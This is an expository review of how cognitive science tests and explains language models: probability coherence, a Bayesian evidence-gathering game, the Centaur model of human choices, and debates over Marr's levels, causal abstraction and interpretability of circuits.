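An employer who uses a language model to rank job applicants needs it to predict how well each would do the job. Psychologists have a precise standard for such judgements, in which probability theory determines which degrees of belief are consistent and decision theory determines which choices follow from them. Researchers can therefore measure how far a person or a model departs from this standard, and then look for a procedure that would produce the same departures.

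### Classic problems and altered ones

In the Linda problem, people read about an outspoken, politically active woman and tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 12 problems from psychology. It answered six correctly, and its six mistakes, including the one about Linda, were all ones that people commonly make. But the problems are famous and GPT-3 had probably seen them in training, and small changes to them led to much stranger answers. In one problem, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 said 20%.

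Binz and Schulz therefore also used tasks that a program could generate in large numbers. On more than 13,000 choices between two gambles, GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people. It showed three of six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people, such as preferring a guaranteed amount to a gamble worth slightly more on average. In another task, GPT-3 had to learn from experience which of two options paid more. People deliberately try the option they know less about when they will have several more turns to use what they learn, but GPT-3 showed no sign of doing this.

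Later models did better on gambles. Ku and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models made almost perfectly rational choices with chain of thought, but without it their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. The models' predictions of what people would choose were far more rational than people's actual choices.

### Probabilities that do not add up

A model's estimate of a single probability may be wrong just because it lacks information. Inconsistent estimates are easier to detect, because the researcher does not need to know the truth. Recall that, for any two events,

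P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a day will be rainy, 0.5 that it will be cold, 0.4 that it will be both and 0.8 that it will be at least one of them. These answers are incoherent because 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.8 should equal zero, but it equals −0.1. The last answer would have to be 0.7 to fit the first three, but the test does not show which of the four is wrong.

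Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested eight identities of this kind on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, and asked for each probability separately. The models' deviations followed the human pattern. In people, the identity above averages close to zero. Clear deviations appear when an identity adds more terms than it subtracts, as in

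P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

One explanation of the human pattern is a theory called the Bayesian Sampler. It proposes that people imagine N instances, count how often the event happens, and combine the count with a prior that favours middling probabilities. If p is the underlying probability and b is the strength of the prior, the average answer is

N/(N + 2b) × p + b/(N + 2b).

With N = 8 and b = 1, this is 0.8p + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities in the second identity are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, which are coherent. The answers will be 0.58, 0.18 and 0.66, so the identity gives 0.58 + 0.18 − 0.66 = 0.10. The prior adds 0.1 to every answer, so its effect cancels when an identity adds and subtracts the same number of terms. This makes the first identity a weak test, which a model could pass by answering 0.5 to every question.

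Zhu and Griffiths suggest that next-token prediction leads models to combine evidence with a prior in a similar way, as Bayesian accounts of in-context learning propose. They acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined instances, fits the models' answers equally well, but they prefer the Bayesian Sampler because it is more consistent with what we know about the training objective.

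The largest of these models were also the most coherent, and some recent models come close to full coherence on a harder test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z).

For example, a claim might come from a news source that is either careful or careless. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the source being careful, based on the source's record, and a probability of 0.9 to the claim being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The claim's probability should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate prompt. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers for a claim's probability differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9.

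Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had gaps more than twice as large, measured in log odds. To find out why, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Many of Gemini's gaps persisted, which suggests its judgements really were inconsistent. In all seven models tested, larger gaps also went with larger errors, so a user could identify some unreliable answers by their large gaps, without knowing the true probabilities.

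### Four buttons

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game to study how people and models arrive at their answers. A player sees four buttons, A to D. One lights up red 90% of the time and green 10% of the time. The other three are red half the time. The player presses one button in each of 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and then has to say which button is biased. Only the final answer counts, so the presses matter only for the evidence they provide.

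Each button starts with a 1/4 probability of being the biased one, and an ideal player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each press. If the player presses A and sees red, they multiply the probability for A by 0.9 and each of the other three by 0.5, then rescale all four to add up to 1.

| Results from pressing A | Probability that A is biased | Probability for each other button |
|---|---|---|
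| None yet | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Red | 37.5% | 20.8% |
| Red, red | 51.9% | 16.0% |
| Red, red, green | 17.8% | 27.4% |

Red multiplies the odds on A by 1.8, while green divides them by 5, so a single green cancels out nearly three reds.

An ideal player names the most probable button at the end. Guiomar and colleagues worked through all possible states of belief and found that, with these settings, the best strategy before that is always to press the most probable button available. A button the player has almost ruled out will be red about half the time whichever button is biased, so pressing it provides little information. The ideal strategy wins 67.8% of games on average, compared with 25% for guessing. It cannot do better because short games provide little evidence and the most useful button is often unavailable.

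Fifty people played in a live competition, and 46 of them finished all 100 games. They won about 61% on average, roughly the same as the best language models.

### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

A player can lose by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from good evidence. To separate these, the researchers calculated how often an ideal player would have named the right button after seeing the results of each player's presses. The sampling loss is 67.8% minus this rate, and the inference loss is this rate minus the player's actual success rate.

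| Players | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People and models therefore reached similar scores in different ways. People gathered evidence almost perfectly, while the models gathered it less well but made fewer mistakes in using it.

Guiomar and colleagues ran eight reasoning models at both low and high effort. High effort reduced inference loss by 10.9 points on average, but sampling loss by only 3.0. If the losses in the table are for the same eight models, high effort removed about four-fifths of the inference loss but little more than a third of the sampling loss, so inference loss did not fall further just because it was larger to begin with. The models also wrote at length when choosing which button to press. The open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, wrote about 8,000 to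 12,000 tokens when choosing a button and 2,000 to 5,000 when giving its final answer.

The comparison with people is flawed because the screen prevented people from pressing unavailable buttons, whereas a model could type the letter of one and waste the round. Leaving out games with invalid presses hardly changed the effect of reasoning, which still reduced inference loss by 10.4 points and sampling loss by 3.9, but that analysis compares models only with each other. People followed the ideal pressing rule more closely than the models did, especially when the most probable button was unavailable, and this is better evidence of a real human advantage. The researchers tried only one set of probabilities, and other settings might require a different strategy.

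*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) found a similar weakness when it compared people with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a video game. Stepping on a tile in the game turns a key, which has to match a pattern at the goal. In 9 of 18 human recordings, the player turned the key again before going to the goal. This could undo a match, but it gave the player another look at how the tile worked. The model did this in one of four plays. However, when the researchers trained the model to check its rules more often, it completed fewer levels in the time allowed. Checking takes time in that game, but the four-button task has a fixed number of presses, so wasting one doesn't help the player.

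### Fitting one model to people and machines

To explain the losses, Guiomar and colleagues built a cognitive model of the ideal player and added several ways it could err. They fitted it to the choices of the people as a group and of each language model, which gave parameter values on the same scales.

The cognitive model keeps a running total h for each button, built from the changes in the log of its Bayesian probability. Each round's change has a weight that depends on the memory parameter β:

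- If β = 0, all evidence counts equally, as it should.
- If β is positive, the player forgets. With β = 0.5, evidence from four rounds ago has a weight of e^(−2), or about 0.14.
- If β is negative, the player is stubborn. With β = −0.5, the first round has full weight and the fifth has a weight of 0.14.

The final choice then follows

P(choose k) ∝ ωₖ × exp(κ × hₖ),

where ωₖ is a bias towards button k that has nothing to do with the evidence. The strategy parameter κ controls how closely the choice follows the evidence. Suppose a player with perfect memory and no bias has seen two reds from A, so that A has a probability of 52%. With κ = 0, the player guesses and picks A 25% of the time. With κ = 1, the player picks A 52% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. With κ = 3, this rises to 92%.

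The rule for presses is similar, with its own strategy parameter, m, which determines how strongly the presses come to follow the evidence as the game goes on. It also includes a tendency to repeat the last press and a penalty for choosing unavailable buttons.

The best players had a β near zero and a high κ, and extended reasoning usually moved the language models in that direction. κ alone accounted for 63% of the variance in the language models' inference loss. The parameters explained sampling less well, with β accounting for 27% of the variance in sampling loss and m for 8%. One reason may be that the cognitive model assumes that players shift steadily towards following the evidence, so it cannot represent a player who suddenly changes strategy.

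For all 38 players, the cognitive model predicted new choices better than a baseline that used only how often the player picked each button. This is a weak test, because the baseline ignores the evidence. A different cognitive model might fit the choices just as well and explain the errors differently. The researchers checked that they could recover known parameter values from simulated games, although β was hard to estimate for players who chose almost at random.

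### Looking inside gpt-oss-20b

The fitted parameters also suggest what to look for in a network's activations. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b's memory was slow to change, so its activations should continue to favour an early candidate even after the evidence no longer supports it. At high effort, they should change with the evidence.

Guiomar and colleagues recorded the model's activations while it played 50 games at low effort and 50 at high effort. For each round, they averaged the activations over the last five tokens of its reasoning. Probes predicted the model's choice from these averages with an R² above 0.8 at both settings. A probe trained at one setting failed at the other, so the model seems to encode its choices differently at low and high effort.

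They then averaged the activations for each of the four choices and followed one game round by round. Around round 11, the evidence shifted from favoring C to favoring A. At high effort, the activations moved away from C's average in round 12, passed close to B's and stayed near A's from round 14. At low effort, they remained near C's average throughout.

This is what the cognitive model predicted, but the researchers acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. The language model may have already written down its choice by the last five tokens of its reasoning, in which case the probes would be detecting a decision already made. The activations might then follow the fitted memory only because both follow the choices. A more convincing test would shift the activations from the C average towards the A average partway through a game and check whether the language model starts to press A.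 The round-by-round comparison also came from a single game.

### Centaur

A cognitive model with a few parameters is easy to interpret but covers only one task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They rewrote the results of 160 psychology experiments as text to create Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people. They then built the model Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B to predict these choices. They kept its original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total.

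*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, Nature, 2025) uses negative log-likelihood as its main measure. This is the average of −log P(the choice the person made), and lower is better. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for each task. The first row is for people whose data the researchers had left out of training, and the other rows are for new experiments.

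| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

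### Does Centaur explain the choices it predicts?

The preprint called Centaur "a foundation model of human cognition", and many psychologists objected to treating it as a step towards a theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* similarly objects that a model that behaved like a person would teach us little about the mind unless we knew why it behaved that way. It adds that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves very implausibly when given absurd instructions.

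A more specific criticism is that Centaur may predict choices without using information about the task. People's successive choices are related, for example because people often repeat their previous choice. Suppose someone chooses between two buttons and repeats the previous choice 80% of the time. A program could use this rate to predict each choice from the one before, with no information about what the buttons were for. Its negative log-likelihood would be 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing and an average of 0.56 for the cognitive models in the table.

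In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu report that Centaur beat the cognitive models even when it was given the history of choices but not the task. Without the history, Centaur did worse than those models on some tasks.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four when they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to choose J every time, and on two when they left only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

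The misleading instruction is weak evidence for this. The prompt still included the person's earlier choices, which did not follow the instruction, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it must make some use of the task. The experiments suggest that much of its advantage over the cognitive models comes from the history of choices, but not that all of it does.

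Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these critics, but one test in their paper is relevant. They had Centaur play a two-option game using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. It scored an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. A model that only continued patterns of choices would be unlikely to do this. But Psych-101 includes experiments with this game, so the result does not show that Centaur could do the same in an unfamiliar one.

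Guiomar and colleagues tested Centaur models on the four-button task, where the models did little better than chance and no better than comparable Llama models. The parameters fitted to the models' choices showed high forgetting and low κ, far from the human values. This is a serious failure for a model meant to generalise to new experiments, although it might be partly because the prompt did not look like Centaur's training text.

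Binz and colleagues also propose using Centaur to help develop theories, which it could do without being a theory itself. If it predicts people's choices much better than the best cognitive model of a task, the cognitive model has probably missed some pattern. Psychologists would still have to work out whether the pattern was about the task or only about the order of the choices.

### One belief behind many answers

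The four-button model assumes that a player's presses and final answer come from the same changing belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a similar assumption in more realistic settings. They gave nine language models 500 cases for each of three tasks: judging whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. They asked 16 separate questions about each case, three about how likely something was and 13 about what to decide, such as whether to test the patient.

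They assumed that each case has a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they fitted

log odds of acting = a + s × log odds of z,

where s is positive. A large s means that the model acts almost whenever z is above a threshold and almost never below it. The threshold is where the right-hand side equals zero. If a = 1.39 and s = 1, for example, the threshold is z = 0.20.

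If the assumption is right, a model's stated probabilities should predict its decisions, and its decisions should predict its stated probabilities. For the most capable models, these predictions usually ranked two cases with different outcomes correctly 80–95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers combined.

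Some questions described the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was above 20%, that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that would win four points or lose one. All three imply a threshold of 20%. Weaker models used different thresholds for the three versions, and often needed a higher probability to bet. Such a model is inconsistent, but its choices may still depend on one underlying belief. The strongest models showed little of this effect and came closest to the thresholds in their instructions.

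Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all of these results and still deny that the models have beliefs, since the answers might agree only because all 16 prompts contained the same patient's record. A further experiment makes it less likely that the shared record explains all of the agreement. They had two of the models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability more than once after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a single case depended on which reasoning came before them. Decisions that followed the same reasoning also usually predicted the stated probabilities better than decisions that followed different reasoning about the same case.

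The patient's record was identical each time, so it cannot explain these differences. The later answers may reflect the same belief because the model takes it from the reasoning text, or because the text produces another internal state that affects them all. Researchers could investigate this by editing the conclusion in the text and checking whether the stated probability and the decisions change together.

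## Do Marr's levels fit a trained neural network?

Guiomar and colleagues described how gpt-oss-20b weighs old evidence, then looked for the same pattern in its activations. In Ku and colleagues' scheme, this was a move from the algorithmic level to the implementation level. Other researchers would describe it differently, because they disagree about which parts of a trained network belong at which level.

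### Three places for an induction head

Induction heads continue patterns from earlier in the text. Ku and colleagues place them at the implementation level, as the counterpart of neural circuits in the brain. Angelou puts circuits at the algorithmic level, because a trained model is an algorithm produced by training, and keeps the implementation level for hardware such as processors and memory chips. Hamrick and Mohamed apply the levels to the learning process, where induction heads have no obvious place because engineers don't build them in. To include them, Hamrick and Mohamed would need a second analysis, this time of the trained network.

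| | Algorithmic level | Implementation level |
|---|---|---|
| Ku and colleagues | The model's representations and the steps it performs | The induction head and its weights |
| Angelou | The induction head, as part of the trained model | Processors and memory |
| Hamrick and Mohamed | The learning procedure | The architecture, optimiser and software |

Whether circuits count as part of the algorithm affects which systems run the same algorithm. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs learned from examples in the prompt, although they have no attention heads. On Ku and colleagues' scheme, an LSTM and a transformer could run the same algorithm using different parts. On Angelou's scheme, which includes circuits in the algorithm, the two networks run different algorithms. This also matters when researchers compare models with people. The brain presumably has nothing exactly like an attention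 head, which would be evidence against a shared algorithm on Angelou's scheme but not on Ku and colleagues'.

Angelou's scheme gives hardware effects their own level, an advantage over Ku and colleagues' scheme, which has no separate place for them. Computers store most fractions inexactly, so two machines can get slightly different results from the same weights. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference could change which one the model writes.

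Angelou accepts that the boundary between levels is a choice that researchers have to argue for. Part of the disagreement may also come from the term "induction head", which covers both a rule and the parts that carry it out. The rule is "find the last occurrence of this token and copy what came next", which a person could follow with a pencil, and the parts are the heads and weights that do this in one model.

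### Do the levels come apart?

Marr could separate a cash register's procedure from its machinery because the same procedure can run on gears or transistors. In a neural network, the weights both store what the network has learned and form part of the machinery that applies it. Ku and colleagues accept that this makes the algorithmic and implementation levels less distinct. James McClelland and colleagues suggested in 2010 that many aspects of behaviour have no functional explanation. If so, the computational level may not always apply.

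In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, Love (2015) doubts that anyone can develop a good theory while working at only one level. Theories at the computational level leave out too much evidence, and very different algorithms can predict the same behaviour. Love argues that even if a scanner could record the state of every neuron at every moment, we would not learn from the recordings alone how to teach children or treat depression.

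Love recommends starting from a model of the algorithm and testing it against evidence from the other levels. In one study, Love's group fitted a learning model to people sorting items by a rule with exceptions. The fitted model estimated how strongly each person recognised each item, and activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, followed the predicted pattern. Guiomar and colleagues took a similar approach with gpt-oss-20b. Love thinks this kind of work calls into question whether we need Marr's divisions at all.

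Researchers already have something like Love's scanner for artificial systems, including microprocessors. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers whose workings engineers understand completely. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the results. Removing certain transistors stopped one game but not another, because those transistors did generic work that only one of the programs needed. An observer might have mistaken one of them for a "Donkey Kong" transistor. Recordings also seemed to show that single transistors responded selectively to particular signals, much as neurons in sensory areas do.

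*The Giant Hippocampus* argues that probes and activation patching repeat this mistake. That claim seems too strong for experiments that test a specific hypothesis. When Dalton tried to move a carry from one sum to another, the hypothesis predicted a particular wrong answer, so a different result could have counted against it. Deleting a component and seeing which tasks fail is much closer to what Jonas and Kording did.

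Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend all three levels in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* with an example from eye movement. A network in the brainstem converts signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. It computes an integral because the eye's position is the integral of its velocity. A description of the neurons alone cannot provide this reason, which depends on the eye.

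The algorithmic level contributes patterns of organisation that work in many materials. For example, two components that inhibit each other can form a switch that turns on at a high input and turns off only at a much lower one. Biologists have found such switches in gene networks, but the explanation of how they work does not depend on what the components are made of.

Bechtel and Shagrir also distinguish levels of analysis from levels of organisation, such as a whole and its parts. Marr's levels are different ways of explaining one mechanism, so they do not have to correspond to different parts of it. This answers much of the objection about blurring. We can ask why copying helps to predict text, what steps the copying takes and which weights carry it out, even though all three questions concern the same set of weights. But we still need a way to tell whether a network follows the steps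 we attribute to it.

### Matching interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a test based on cause and effect. They treat an algorithm as a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one, and describe a network in the same way. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of its variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the network's activations. In symbols,

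τ(Run(network after change i)) = Run(algorithm after change ω(i)),

where τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for changes.

Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and we suspect that it adds x and y first. For 1, 2 and 3, the partial sum is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5 and 2, the partial sum is 9. If we put that 9 into the first problem, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also answer 12 when we make the matching change to its activations. An algorithm that adds y and z first has a partial sum of 7 for the second problem, and moving that 7 into the first problem gives 1 + 7 = 8. Both algorithms give 6 for the original problem, but the swap distinguishes them. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

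The partial sum need not be in a single unit. Imagine that the network has two hidden units,

u = x + y + 3z and v = x + y − z,

and that its answer is (u + v)/2. The units hold 12 and 0 in the first problem, and 15 and 7 in the second. Copying u alone from the second problem to the first gives 7.5, copying v alone gives 9.5 and copying both gives 11, so no simple swap of units produces 12. But (u + 3v)/4 always equals x + y, and (u − v)/4 always equals z. If we change the first combination from 3 to 9 and keep the second at 3, the units become 18 and 6, and the network answers 12.

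Distributed alignment search, the method Boguraev and colleagues used on filler-gap sentences, looks for combinations like these. Geiger and colleagues describe its use on networks that had learned to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether both pairs contained matching objects or both contained different ones. The natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results. The researchers could not map its variables onto groups of individual units, but they could after rotating the space of activations, a linear change of the kind used in the example.

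*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) cautions that, under the general definition, a network and an algorithm can give the same results for every matching intervention even if each variable doesn't have its own place in the network. A definition that locates concepts must also require a separate block of units, or of combinations of units, for each variable.

### Several algorithms in one network

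A different network might hold x, y and z in three separate units and add them all in a single step, without computing a partial sum. We can still describe its state by the three combinations x + y, x − y and z. If we raise x + y from 3 to 9 and keep the other two fixed, the network outputs 12. If we instead describe the state by y + z, y − z and x, raising y + z from 5 to 7 with the other two fixed gives 8. The network therefore passes the test for both orders of addition, although it uses neither. All these combinations are linear, so allowing only linear maps would not remove the ambiguity.

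*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such ambiguity is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. We can build XOR from simpler operations in several ways. For example, we can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or check separately for each of the two cases where only one input is 1.

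The researchers tried both of the usual strategies for explaining a network:

- **Finding a circuit and then interpreting it.** They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, which makes 45,543 in total.
- **Choosing an algorithm and then looking for it.** They tested two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed every intervention test. Both algorithms passed somewhere.

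Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but still left more than one explanation.

These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so an experimenter has few chances to tell explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues partly addressed this with a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers accept that the problem might disappear in language models, but think that anyone who expects this should explain why.

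One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. When critics objected that distributed alignment search can activate pathways a network does not normally use, its defenders replied in part that the resulting explanations still allow prediction and control. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model adds in the same way as a person, because the answer depends on which of the rival explanations they choose.

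Alternatively, many of the circuits may be versions of one mechanism, as the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid choosing an explanation by developing a method for estimating whether two models share an interpretation without having to say what it is.

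### Almost any algorithm in any network

In the examples so far, a simple linear change was enough to find the algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

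- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network gets the task right.

The network with units u and v violates the assumption that different inputs produce different activations, because the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 produce identical ones. The sum y + z is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second, so no map from the activations, however complicated, could recover it. The network therefore cannot be interpreted as adding y and z first. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly produces different activations for different inputs, if we ignore rounding.

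If the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough map can compute the answer itself and then insert activations that make the network produce it. Hewitt and Liang had a similar worry when they tested whether probes were learning the task themselves.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on real networks. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the second sentence starts with the first or second of the two names. With a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained Pythia models, which could not do the task at all. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training. The fit of linear maps improved roughly as the model learned the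 task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats failures like these as a statistical problem. Its title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that showed apparent activity because neuroscientists had deliberately left out a standard correction for running many tests. The more explanations a researcher considers, the more likely a false one will fit. An untrained network is a useful control against this, because an explanation that fits it as well as the trained network cannot be about what the model has learned.

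The result is less damaging in practice than in theory. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on sentences with new names, the fit was poor. They describe the perfect map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. In another experiment, on comparing pairs, none of their maps exceeded about 50% for an algorithm that simply copied the first object to an internal variable, although they had proved that a suitable map exists. They suspect that their maps were not powerful enough.

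Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, ordinary physical objects would implement every program. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the right causes and effects, but Sutter and colleagues' result meets that requirement. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements any algorithm that passes the test, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network.

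Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation has to predict new cases. If a child has learned to compare shapes and faces by checking each pair, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If the child fails, we have misdescribed what the child learned, even if the description fitted the original trials. They cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether models would get altered versions of a task right. They think linear maps may be a good guide because later layers can easily use information in that form, but they don't claim this is true of every network.

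This reply is convincing against maps that work only on familiar names. It does not rule out the two false descriptions of the network that adds three numbers in one step, because they work for any numbers we choose. To reject them, we would need another reason, such as a preference for descriptions without extra steps.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

Even researchers who knew exactly what they were looking for could not check every circuit in a large model. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. One of its well-known circuits, for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, contains 26 heads.

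A search through many possibilities can still be easy if a clever method avoids most of them. In work published in 2024 and 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search for circuits are computationally intractable, so we should not expect any method to be both fast and correct for every network. These results concern the worst cases, so a particular trained model may be easier to search, but researchers cannot assume that it is.

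In practice, researchers use shortcuts, such as testing one component at a time, and these can miss parts of a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes how this happens. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Damaging one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. If both heads are necessary, damaging either one shows that it matters, but restoring only one in a damaged network does nothing. A researcher who only damages heads or only restores them will therefore miss some arrangements.

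Méloux and colleagues mention the hardness results as a reason interpretability may always leave several explanations open. Hardness and non-uniqueness are different problems, since a circuit could be unique and still very hard to find. But they make each other worse, because a researcher who has found one good circuit usually can't check whether there are others.

### Proposals to change the scheme

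Some of the proposed changes are older than language models. Allen Newell and John Anderson both suggested dividing the algorithmic level into algorithms and the cognitive architecture that runs them. This would suit a transformer fairly well, with attention and layers as the architecture and match-and-copy as one of the learned algorithms. In 2012, Tomaso Poggio, Marr's former collaborator, proposed adding learning as a level. Hamrick and Mohamed's account of training would belong at that level, alongside accounts of the trained model at the other levels.

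*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) instead divides the implementation level into three: a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions that keep an organism going, and the organism's interaction with its environment. The division is meant for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, which might depend on whether a program runs on chips or in a living body. It would be less useful for deciding which level an induction head belongs to.

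*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), classifies explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies them to in-context learning and to grokking (delayed generalisation). Separating organisation from analysis avoids the confusion that Bechtel and Shagrir warned about. Temporal scope is also useful because it separates explanations of why induction heads form during training from explanations of what they do with a particular prompt. Marr's levels do not make this distinction, which is one reason Hamrick and Mohamed's classification differs so much from Ku and colleagues'.

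Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, keeps Marr's levels but argues that researchers have not yet given an adequate account of language models at the algorithmic one. Kelly counts the architecture as well as the hardware as implementation, and considers three common descriptions of what lies between that and the training objective:

- As sequence models, language models predict text, but this describes the pressure that shaped them and not what resulted.
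- As collections of circuits, they have identifiable parts, but a parts list does not explain the whole machine.
- As something like minds, they show organised reasoning, but this description does not say what mechanism produces it or why small changes to a task can make it fail.

Kelly wants a "middle-level theory" that would connect these descriptions, and suggests that it treat language models as systems that compress the patterns in human text. Kelly draws a comparison with Sadi Carnot, who worked out what any theory of heat engines would have to explain before the physics needed for one existed.

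Critics are right that most known circuits explain only a single narrow task. But Marr did not require one algorithm for all of vision, and his theory with Poggio covered only how the brain combines images from the two eyes. By that standard, the account of how small networks use rotations to do modular addition is already a good algorithmic-level explanation. Compression is a property of the whole model, and we can know that a model compresses text without knowing what steps it takes to add 36 and 59.
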